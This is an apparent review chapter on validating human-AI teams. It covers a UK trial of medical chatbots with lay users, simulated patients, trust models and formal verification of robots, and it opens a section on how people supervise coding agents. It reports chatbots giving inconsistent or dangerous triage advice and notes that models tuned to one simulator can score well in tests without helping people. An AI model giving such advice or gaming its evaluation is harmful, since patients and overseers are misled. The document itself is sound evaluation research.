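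Before applying a result to a new group, testers can check whether it is likely to carry over by giving that group a few dozen cases to do alone and comparing their scores with those of the original participants. If the scores differ, the joint result is unlikely to carry over, especially if one group scores above the machine and the other below it. Similar scores are only weak evidence that it will, because two groups can be equally accurate and still differ in how readily they defer to a machine. For example, a chatbot that helps doctors may do little for patients. The experiment with the public in the next section directly tests whether such a chatbot helps patients.

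Familiarity with the system is another difference. The organisers of DASH 3 rotated junior and senior operators from three countries through the experiment, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. That is a better mix than most laboratories manage. But in the first DASH, the operators who tested the tools had also helped to design them by suggesting changes to the developers during the sprint. They knew why the software worked as it did and may have had some of its faults fixed before the final comparison. A crew that receives the finished software a year later has neither advantage, so the final comparison should use crews who have never met the developers.

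## Medical chatbots: tests without users and tests with them

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad headache usually has no medical training and no instruction in using the chatbot, and she decides alone whether to call an ambulance or go to bed. Developers often test the large language models (LLMs) behind such chatbots on questions from medical licensing exams, which supply all the relevant facts and involve no user. A systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, covered four studies of how well LLMs judge the urgency of symptoms, and none of the studies had patients enter their own symptoms.

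### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three models with and without users. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and proceeded as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance.
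2. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate.
3. Participants received up to two scenarios at random. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.
4. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they considered relevant. One match with the doctors' list made the answer correct.

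The researchers collected 600 responses from each group, and another 600 from each model after giving it the full scenarios directly. This is close to the three-arm design in the previous section, except that the control group had another kind of help, so the comparison shows whether a chatbot improves on what people already do.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

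The models were much worse at choosing the level of care, averaging 56.3% correct. Across all four groups, people chose correctly in 43% of responses, and the chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group. With 600 responses per group, the 95% interval for a difference extends about six percentage points either way, so the chatbots may have made these decisions slightly better or worse. All four groups tended to underestimate the scenarios' urgency.

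### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the models mentioned, so readers can follow the loss in two steps.

| Share with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
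| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss is partly due to what users left out. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the reply. One user seems to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

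The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that two people described the same brain haemorrhage to a chatbot in similar words and received opposite advice. The chatbot correctly told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but advised the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room. Since an LLM can give different answers to the same message, one pair of conversations can't prove that the wording made the difference. But neither user could have known that the advice might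 have been different.

The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of the users whose model did so named one in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than random picks from the suggestions would have been. In the terms of the previous section, they had trouble with discrimination. The scoring may slightly exaggerate this loss, because users listed fewer conditions than the models and so had fewer chances of a match.

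Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the first loss by showing participants results that the researchers had already obtained. In March 2024, they gave 600 people in Germany a description that a real patient had written before deciding whether to seek care. Participants judged how urgent the case was, saw a result from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and judged again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

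The researchers entered the whole case in this experiment, so users could not leave anything out. The result with ChatGPT therefore suggests that better questioning alone may not be enough. However, ChatGPT's advice may have been no more accurate than the participants' own first answers, in which case even perfect use of it would not have helped. The gain with Ada shows that lay people change their minds when they get good advice in a form they can use.

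### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human users could have predicted their results. The first used 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their score for choosing care. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

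Exam scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios users would find hard. Some of this mismatch could be noise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten the haemorrhage, so a single answer could change a score by ten points or more. But noise cannot explain why exam scores were so consistently higher.

The second substitute was a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person in a test. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient in every conversation. Using a prompt adapted from earlier research, they instructed it to behave like someone without medical knowledge, to use everyday words and not to invent symptoms. The simulated patient consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

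The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Both figures were far higher than for people who used the same models. A developer who compared the simulated results with those of the human control group would have concluded that the chatbots helped people recognise their condition, although real users did worse at this than the control group.

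A simulator that overestimates people's accuracy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard for them. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicted people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of zero means that the simulated patients' accuracy does not help predict people's accuracy.

| Chatbot | Slope, level of care | Slope, relevant condition |
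|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation did not help predict how well people named conditions. It perhaps predicted how well they chose the level of care better than Bean and colleagues' phrase "only weakly predictive" suggests. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never. With such scores, a slope of 0.33 means that people were about 33 percentage points more accurate in the scenarios that the simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. Even a simulator that separated easy scenarios from hard ones perfectly would have a slope well below one if nearly all its scores were 0% or 100%. Still, each slope is based on only ten scenarios, and the one for Command R+ could easily be zero.

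### Why testers want simulated users

Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for two conversations, or about £2,900 in total. Saving money is therefore a weaker reason to simulate users here than it would be with airline pilots, although the doctors' time and the software cost more. A better reason is that simulation allows many more tests. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It took the correct route through the charts in 99.1% of 37,200 simulated cases. At Bean and colleagues' rate, that many human conversations would cost about £42,000 in fees. The simulation shows that the software follows the charts when a simulated patient answers, across many styles of conversation, but it doesn't measure how often real patients would answer well enough.

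Speed matters even more. The Oxford results appeared in a journal in February 2026, about sixteen months after the last conversation. Tests with people are hard to repeat for every release, as the previous section described, whereas a simulation can run on the day a developer finishes a new model. It can also present the same patient to every model and include emergencies in which a wrong answer would endanger a real patient.

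Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, use simulation as a check before any prospective clinical use, a limited role that suits it. Their company, Verily, froze one version of its health assistant, ran it with simulated patients and had doctors review the results. A chatbot that misses a heart attack clearly described by a cooperative simulated patient is not ready for real patients. Passing that test is much weaker evidence of readiness, because real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly.

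### How closely simulated users match people

Direct comparisons between simulated and human users were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and rarely frustrated or ambiguous. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people and received more favourable ratings from them.

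Testers can't correct the results of simulated users by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies with the difficulty of the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other groups. A health service that relied on simulated users could overlook problems that affect only some of its patients.

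Neither study involved medical advice, but the medical evidence is similar. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compared 240 recorded practice consultations by medical students with 792 generated ones. The generated patients scored higher, especially for recalling information and giving relevant answers. That is good for teaching students, but it suggests such patients are too forthcoming for testing a chatbot, since more than half of the sampled Oxford users began by giving incomplete information. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026), which used Chinese consultations, found that many models sounded too formal and showed little personality.

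The more favourable evidence comes from other fields. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites SimulatorArena, a study in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Such rankings may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a product, but they do not establish whether either version is safe, because the better of the two may still mislead most of its users.

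### What would validate a simulated user

Most checks on simulated patients test whether they sound right. *ProMed* (2025), for example, had an LLM judge whether its simulator's answers were relevant and factual, and confirmed the judgement by hand on 50 samples. Its default simulator answered from all the facts of the case. A simulated patient that forgot a medication or left out an embarrassing symptom would do badly on such a check, although many real patients do the same.

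Asking doctors whether a simulated patient seems realistic has problems too. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared two simulators in 41 dialogues. They preferred the new one in 46% of cases and the old one in 24%, but their agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.48 when they gave a definite judgement within their own field. Doctors also know how patients talk to doctors, but people may talk to a chatbot differently.

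*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) used 21 conversations about respiratory illness to measure how closely simulated patients' replies resembled those of human actors in meaning, conversational behaviour, language and emotion. No model was best in every respect. But each model received the clinician's original questions in order, whatever it had answered before. A simulated patient's omission therefore could not send the consultation in the wrong direction, as a patient's omission can with a real chatbot.

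A stronger validation would test whether the simulator predicts results with people. The tester would fix the simulator's design, record its predictions for several chatbots and scenarios, and only then run the same tests with people. Three comparisons would matter:

- **Success rates:** how far the predicted rates are from the real ones, overall and for each group of patients.
- **Kinds of failure:** whether simulated users leave out the same symptoms and reject the same good advice as people do.
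- **New chatbots:** whether the predictions hold for a chatbot that the simulator's designers did not use for tuning.

The predictions should also beat a simple guess, such as assuming that people score the same in every scenario. In the Oxford data for naming conditions, that guess would have done at least as well as the simulated patients. The mathematical models of operators in the next section need the same kind of check.

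Human results must be precise enough to check a simulator against. The Oxford study had about 60 responses per model in each scenario, which leaves a margin of about 12 percentage points either way if the true rate is 40%. Reducing this to five points would take about 370 responses per scenario, or 3,700 for one chatbot in ten scenarios. If each person gave two responses and was paid £2.25, the fees would total about £4,200. A company with millions of users could afford this, but the simulator would need to be rechecked as chatbots and people's habits change.

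Some designers have begun to simulate users who give incomplete information. The simulated lay users in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) kept a private record of their case and revealed parts of it as the conversation went on. The designers based the pattern of conversations on 10,965 real ones, but used only counts of each category. The right mix of question types does not ensure that simulated patients with chest pain leave out what real ones leave out. The designers also used the simulator to produce training material, and a model trained with one simulator may do well in tests with a similar one without being any more useful to people.

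### Newer models

OpenAI responded to the Oxford study by noting that it had since retired the tested model. A spokesperson said current models were significantly better at answering health questions and cited internal data showing fewer errors, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Scores on tests without users have kept rising. In a 2026 comparison of GPT, Gemini and Claude, Gemini answered 97.4% of licensing-exam questions correctly, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* lists the versions as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. But the older models had already reached passing scores on such questions, and people using them still did badly.

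Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 cases that researchers revealed in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. That weakness matters more to users who give only some of the relevant information, since a user who stops after two messages may never get past the stage of listing possibilities.

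Judging urgency is also difficult for chatbots, and the results depend on how testers ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, directed more than half of the emergencies to less urgent care. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects to the exam-style format, which forces the model to choose one letter even if it would normally ask a question first. With the cases rewritten as ordinary patient messages, the average accuracy of five newer models rose from 63.6% to 70.1%. The objection is fair, but about three in ten answers were still wrong in the better format, and no patients took part.

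A chatbot that asks for missing details might reduce the first loss in the Oxford experiment. Google researchers built one for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), and 130 people rated it more helpful and relevant than the ordinary version of the same model. Those ratings don't show whether they made better decisions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 American adults used either a Google chatbot that prepares patients for a doctor's appointment or a minimally prompted one. Clinicians' assessments and participants' ratings did not correlate significantly, so a developer cannot use patients' satisfaction in place of expert review. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either chatbot was better than a web search.

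People with medical training get more from these systems. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the LLM users got the diagnosis right and none of the other students did. Medical students have learned which symptoms to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis in a list, so they are less likely to have either of the problems seen in the Oxford study.

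The results for qualified doctors are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the third, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The two later trials therefore showed augmentation, because doctors did better with AI than without it, but not synergy, because they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

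It is still unclear whether the gap has narrowed for the public. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is a randomised trial of 6,360 adults in China, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran from April to July 2025 and described in *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Participants each read one of 48 short cases and answered without help, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases. Recording a first answer improves on the Oxford design because it shows whether the chatbot changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

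The trial's exclusion rules could make the chatbot look better than it would in ordinary use. Only people with a record of careful survey work could take part, and the researchers dropped anyone who answered "don't know". They also excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes, but set the limit at three minutes for search-engine users. A worried person who asks one question and accepts the first reply would probably have been excluded for finishing too quickly, yet such people are among those most endangered by a misleading answer. Counting everyone who started, as drug trials usually do, would avoid this problem.

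The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, repeated over time. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, comparing such testing to clinical trials of new medicines. Unlike a medicine, a chatbot may change within months of its trial, so one trial before release would not be enough. Every version could be held to the same minimum standard, that people using the chatbot do at least as well as a control group using their usual sources. All three 2024 models would have failed this standard on naming a relevant condition.

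## Replacing the operator with a model: formal verification and run-time estimates

Trials with people are slow, and a software update can make their results out of date. Besides having a language model play the user, engineers have proposed two other substitutes. The first is to combine mathematical models of the operator and the machine and prove that the two together are safe. The second is to have the system estimate the operator's trust while she works, so that it can respond when her trust is too high or too low. Either could reduce the number of people a test needs, but both depend on data that only people can provide.

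### Ways to model an operator

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has some property, for example that a robot never lets go of an object before the person has hold of it. A common tool is a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there, so engineers can look for the fault. Unlike a trial or simulation, which covers only the cases that someone ran, a model checker covers every case in the model, but it cannot find a danger that the modeller left out.

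*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* notes that safety analysis traditionally treats the operator only as someone who reduces hazards, although operators fail too. The models it reviews differ in how much of a person they represent. Task models break a job into smaller and smaller activities, down to single actions. An engineer can add errors, such as a skipped step, and use a model checker to find out whether any of them leads to danger. Cognitive architectures, such as ACT-R and SOAR, are programs that simulate memory, attention and reasoning. Errors can arise from the simulated thinking without being added by hand, but the extra detail makes proofs much harder.

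Other models represent what the operator believes the machine is doing. Mode confusion occurs when this belief is wrong, for instance when the operator thinks the autopilot is holding altitude but it is descending. A model checker can search for sequences of events that cause this. One group proposed building the model of the operator's beliefs from questionnaires and refining it step by step, but according to the survey, getting an accurate mental model from a person is still a challenge.

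Probabilistic models address trust most directly. They treat the operator as being in a hidden state, such as high or low trust, and assign each state a probability that the operator will rely on the machine and a probability of moving to another state. Formal verification has made little use of these models. Of the twelve lines of formal work the survey compares, only one handles probabilities, and it deals with errors in carrying out tasks. The survey lists models of trust only among the simulations.

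One obstacle is the size of the combined model. An operator model with 20 states, a machine model with 1,000 and a model of the surroundings with 500 can combine into one with ten million states, and each new detail multiplies the total. The survey also found that cognitive architectures are brittle and take a lot of work to build. Probabilistic models are easier to build, but they may not scale to industrial systems. They also generalise poorly to new tasks and contexts, so a probability measured in one cockpit may be wrong in another.

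### A two-state operator

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a model with two states of trust. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could reach for an object by itself or ask for help. If it reached by itself, the participant could let it continue or interrupt and steer the arm with a joystick. The researchers set the robot's success rates and estimated the rest of the model from participants' behaviour. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low, especially when obstacles blocked the direct path to the object.

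A smaller version with invented numbers shows what such a model can prove. Suppose the robot always tries by itself and fails at f = 10% of the objects it reaches for. The operator interrupts 30% of attempts when her trust is high and 80% when it is low. She therefore lets the robot go ahead with probability x = 0.7 when her trust is high and y = 0.2 when it is low. One failure that she sees makes her trust low, one success makes it high again, and an interruption leaves it unchanged. The chance of an uncorrected failure follows in four steps:

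1. Her trust falls from high to low when she lets the robot go ahead and it fails: fx = 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.
2. Her trust rises from low to high when she lets the robot go ahead and it succeeds: (1 − f)y = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
3. In the long run, rises and falls balance, so her trust is high in 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 72% of attempts.
4. The robot fails without correction in 0.1 × (0.72 × 0.7 + 0.28 × 0.2) = 5.6% of attempts.

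In general, the rate of uncorrected failures is

U = fxy / (fx + (1 − f)y)

If the requirement is at most 6%, the model passes. But suppose the 30% and 80% come from 20 observed attempts in each state of trust, with 6 interruptions in the first and 16 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 12% to 54% and 56% to 94%.

| Operator | Interrupts, high trust | Interrupts, low trust | Attempts with high trust | Uncorrected failures |
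|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 30% | 80% | 72% | 5.6% |
| Both at the lower limit | 12% | 56% | 82% | 8.0% |
| Both at the upper limit | 54% | 94% | 54% | 2.8% |

Assuming that both estimates are wrong in the same direction is somewhat pessimistic, but the data are compatible with a system that clearly passes and with one that clearly fails. The proof is correct, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the interruption probabilities, which have to come from experiments with people. Estimating the 30% figure to within five percentage points would take about 320 attempts.

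The model also assumes that the operator interrupts good and bad attempts equally often. An operator who can see that the arm is about to hit the shelf will do better than 5.6%, and one who interrupts mostly when the robot would have succeeded will do worse. Testers therefore have to measure how often the operator interrupts when the robot is about to fail, and only one attempt in ten gives them a useful observation. If failures are rare enough to surprise the operator each time, testers again need the trial with 300 people. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, which involved no formal proof, had the same weakness.

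### Acting on an estimate of trust

Mangalindan and colleagues then used their model while the robot worked. The robot continually estimated the probability that the operator's trust was high, and chose between reaching for the object and asking for help. The human-robot team earned three points when the robot collected an object by itself, one when it asked for help and none when the operator interrupted. The team lost four points when the robot failed.

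With the invented numbers above, an attempt that the operator leaves alone earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3 points on average. If her trust is high, she leaves it alone 70% of the time, so trying averages 1.61 points, more than the one point for asking. If her trust is low, trying averages only 0.46 points, so the robot should ask. The actual robot also took later attempts into account. In a second experiment with people, the robot that used trust estimates did better than one that ignored trust.

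The robot can't observe trust, so it has to infer it from what happens. Suppose it starts with a 72% probability that trust is high, and the operator interrupts. By Bayes' rule, the probability drops to

0.72 × 0.3 / (0.72 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.8) = 49%

and a second interruption lowers it to 27%. This works without stopping her to fill in a questionnaire or attaching a heart-rate monitor. But if she interrupted because she was bored and wanted to use the joystick, the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion. Mangalindan and colleagues found that the model's estimates corresponded to what participants reported about their trust. That is useful evidence for the estimates, although it inherits the weaknesses of self-reports.

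### CRiDiT

The robot adapts to trust in order to score more points, whether or not that trust is justified. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, a paper from September 2026, tried to correct miscalibrated trust during use. Their prototype is a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks, built on one of OpenAI's language models. It works as follows:

1. **Starting values.** A questionnaire gives the user's initial trust, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. The machine's initial trustworthiness, M, is 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.
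2. **Evidence about the machine.** Before the chatbot answers, an observer can record an event, such as a flaw or a correction, and rate its severity. The software divides the evidence into weight for "trustworthy", weight for "untrustworthy" and undecided weight. M is the first of these plus half the undecided weight.
3. **Evidence about the user.** She reads the answer, accepts or rejects it, and gives four ratings, including how reliable and predictable it seems. Her decision counts for about 85% of the update to H and her ratings for about 15%.
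4. **Comparison.** The software calculates the gap H − M. A gap above a threshold counts as over-trust, and one equally far below zero as under-trust. The threshold is 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.
5. **Intervention.** The user sees a warning to check the output or, if she seems to trust it too little, a message that she can rely on it. The language model may also receive an instruction to correct or explain its answer.

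This resembles the comparison of P_trust with P_auto in the first section, but M is a general exam score that is then adjusted by an observer's judgements, not a measure of how often the chatbot is right. Participants' initial trust ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so this comparison put all of them in "under-trust" before they had asked the chatbot anything. The calculation also leaves out P_man, so it doesn't show whether a user would have done better without the chatbot.

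Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of task, and the software logged 144 steps. Participants believed they were dealing with an ordinary chatbot, but a hidden researcher chose the interventions and supplied the evidence about the machine. The study had no control group and did not assign interventions at random, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that the interventions caused any change in trust. They wanted to find out whether the parts worked together and where the design fell short of its requirements.

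It fell short in several places. The software found a gap large enough to act on in 103 of the 144 steps. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold because they carried the most risk, but they triggered action least often (64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks) because their gaps were smaller. When over-trust led only to a warning, H stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Explanations that added information without correcting anything raised H in three of four cases of over-trust, when H needed to fall.

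Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the observer records each correction as favourable evidence. This raises M automatically, so the gap shrinks even if the user's trust does not change. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose.

Timing caused another false reading. In one session with a legal task, the observer recorded a flaw and M dropped to 0.49 while H stayed at 0.88. The software registered serious over-trust, but the participant had not yet seen the flawed answer. H fell to 0.65 once she saw it. The order of events can therefore look like bad calibration in a log of this kind.

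Ding and colleagues want the next version to gather evidence automatically, start from performance on the task at hand and randomise the interventions. These changes would allow a proper test of whether the warnings and corrections help. Okamura and Yamada's experiment with simulated drones, described in the first section, had already come closer to such a test because the researchers controlled the drone's reliability.

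### Validating a system that adapts to trust

A system that responds to its operator's trust needs more testing than one that does not. Its estimate of that trust can be wrong, its intervention can fail or backfire, and the operator may change her behaviour once she has learned how the system reacts.

Suppose over-trust affects 50 of 1,000 decisions. A detector that catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others gives 40 justified warnings and 95 unjustified ones. Because fewer than a third of the warnings are justified, the operator may learn to ignore them, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings. If the detector is much better, she may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the machine's answer is correct. Testers would then need to find out whether her trust in the detector is calibrated, as well as her trust in the machine.

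Adaptation can also invalidate the numbers used in an earlier proof. The interruption probabilities in the two-state example apply to a robot that always tries by itself. Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates suggest that asking for help with hard objects can raise trust, so a robot that starts to ask will change how often people interrupt it. The robot may also treat the same object differently for two operators because they behaved differently earlier. Testers would have to compare the adaptive version with a fixed one, using people who have worked with each long enough to form habits.

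Monitoring the machine alone is easier than monitoring trust, which nothing measures directly. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* combines ground tests with two in-flight safeguards: a watchdog that predicts when a neural network's performance will degrade, and guardrails that enforce hard limits. For example, a guardrail can compare a satellite's measured orientation with a limit. The framework leaves collaboration and interaction to future work.

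### Checking proof, simulation and trials against one another

Proofs, simulations and trials with people miss different errors, so engineers can use each method to check the others. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) tried this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, using a humanoid robot that hands over a table leg. The robot holds out the leg, and the person looks at it and pulls gently. The robot should let go only if its sensors register the person's gaze, pull and hand position. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

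| Method | First result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Trials with 10 people | 88% of 100 handovers | (no change) |

The disagreement led the researchers to find errors in both models. The formal model did not allow for the robot dropping the leg, and it let the sensors retry until they gave the right reading. The simulated robot dropped the leg in 20% of runs, while the real one dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests. The simulation also exposed a crash in the control software that occurred once in 500 runs and had not occurred in the trials. A developer who relied on the first proof would have accepted a robot that missed its target.

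The close agreement at the end is less impressive because the researchers had adjusted both models to the trials. The final formal result is almost exactly the product of four rates they put in: 92.9% for the pressure sensor, 96.9% for the location sensor, 98% for the grip and 99.8% for the software. This accounts for the failures that had already occurred but does not show that the model can predict the success rate with a heavier object or less practised people. Testing that would require making a prediction before running new trials, as with simulated patients.

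The human part of the model remained very simple, with a person who never lost interest and always looked, pulled and placed her hand correctly. In the trials, all seven failures of the pressure sensor occurred when someone pulled more gently than usual. The model represented this variation between people as a fault in the machine. Two of the ten volunteers accounted for seven of the twelve failed handovers, so an average failure rate may describe few of the volunteers well. All ten had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight had experience of robotics.

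This also limits what the proof shows about safety. The model checker found that the robot always met another requirement, that it must not let go if the person is not ready. But the modelled person was always ready when it mattered, and so were the volunteers in all 100 handovers. The simulated person was always ready too. The simulation counted 53 runs as cases of an unready person because it judged readiness by the robot's sensors, and in those runs a sensor failed to register her pull or the position of her hand. None of the three methods therefore tested what the robot does when a person is not ready, so neither the simulation nor the trials could support the proof.

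In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) doubt that even consistent evidence from several methods will be enough for systems that work in very varied conditions. They suggest continuing to verify such systems during use. This requires an independent way to decide whether the system is behaving correctly, which they describe as an unresolved problem. Their assessment excludes the calibration of users' trust.

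### Looking for failures of the pair during design

In the handover study, nobody had included a person who was not ready. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to find such omissions before there is a system to test. "Left shifting" means moving this work to an earlier point on the project's timeline. Their analysis has five steps:

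1. Draw the activities of the person and the AI side by side.
2. Mark every point where one passes information to the other.
3. Go through a list of general failures at each point. The AI's output may be wrong, biased or unstable, for example, and the person may ignore it or use it for something its designers did not intend.
4. Turn each general failure into a specific one for this system.
5. Trace its causes and consequences through the diagram.

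Their example is an imaginary assistant that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The recommendation might keep changing because of small changes in the data, or the controller might not be able to understand it in time. She may then ignore the assistant, even when it is right, or accept its advice without understanding it. Designers could make the recommendation more stable by changing it only when a new order is clearly better, which is easy to do at this stage.

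Larwood and colleagues did not test the method on a real system or with controllers. The method lists possible failures but does not estimate how often they will happen. For validation, it is mainly useful for identifying situations that later trials should include, such as one in which a controller has seen the recommendation change three times in a minute.

### Whether crude models are good enough

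Modelling the operator as two states of trust, or as a perfectly attentive person waiting for a table leg, greatly simplifies human behaviour. Webster and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that such a model will ever capture the full complexity of that behaviour, but they argue that a handover involves only a tiny part of it and that verification still needs a model of the person, however coarse. Engineers can also change the probabilities to represent someone who is tired or distracted. Leaving the person out would not avoid this simplification, because a safety case that ignores operator error in effect assumes a perfect operator.

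This is a good defence of using crude models to find faults. If a model checker finds that pressing two buttons in the wrong order disables an alarm, the finding is useful as long as a real person might press them that way, even if the model does not predict how often. The defence is weaker when the aim is to prove safety, because the model may leave out a dangerous kind of behaviour.

A safety proof can avoid assumptions about how people behave by letting the modelled operator do anything at any moment, including nothing. Some of the work on mode confusion in the survey comes close to this, exploring every unexpected input that could trigger a flight-guidance mode. However, a machine that depends on its operator to correct its failures cannot be proved safe this way, because the model includes operators who never correct them.

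For such machines, engineers can work backwards from the limit to calculate how good the operator has to be. In the two-state example, if she interrupts 80% of attempts when her trust is low, she must interrupt at least 23% when it is high to stay within the 6% limit. Testers can then check whether real operators reach 23%. If the true rate is 30%, testers need about 240 high-trust attempts to have an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that it is at least 23%. They need more if many of the attempts come from the same few people.

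## AI coding agents: how far people check their work

Programmers began using AI agents on real software before anyone had tested how well people supervise them, so most of the evidence comes from use. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, change code and run commands. The user describes a task, and the agent works through a series of steps until it finishes or needs an answer. With Claude Code, the agent that the AI company Anthropic sells, the user has several chances to catch a mistake:

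1. **Plan.** The agent may first propose a plan, which she can accept or reject.
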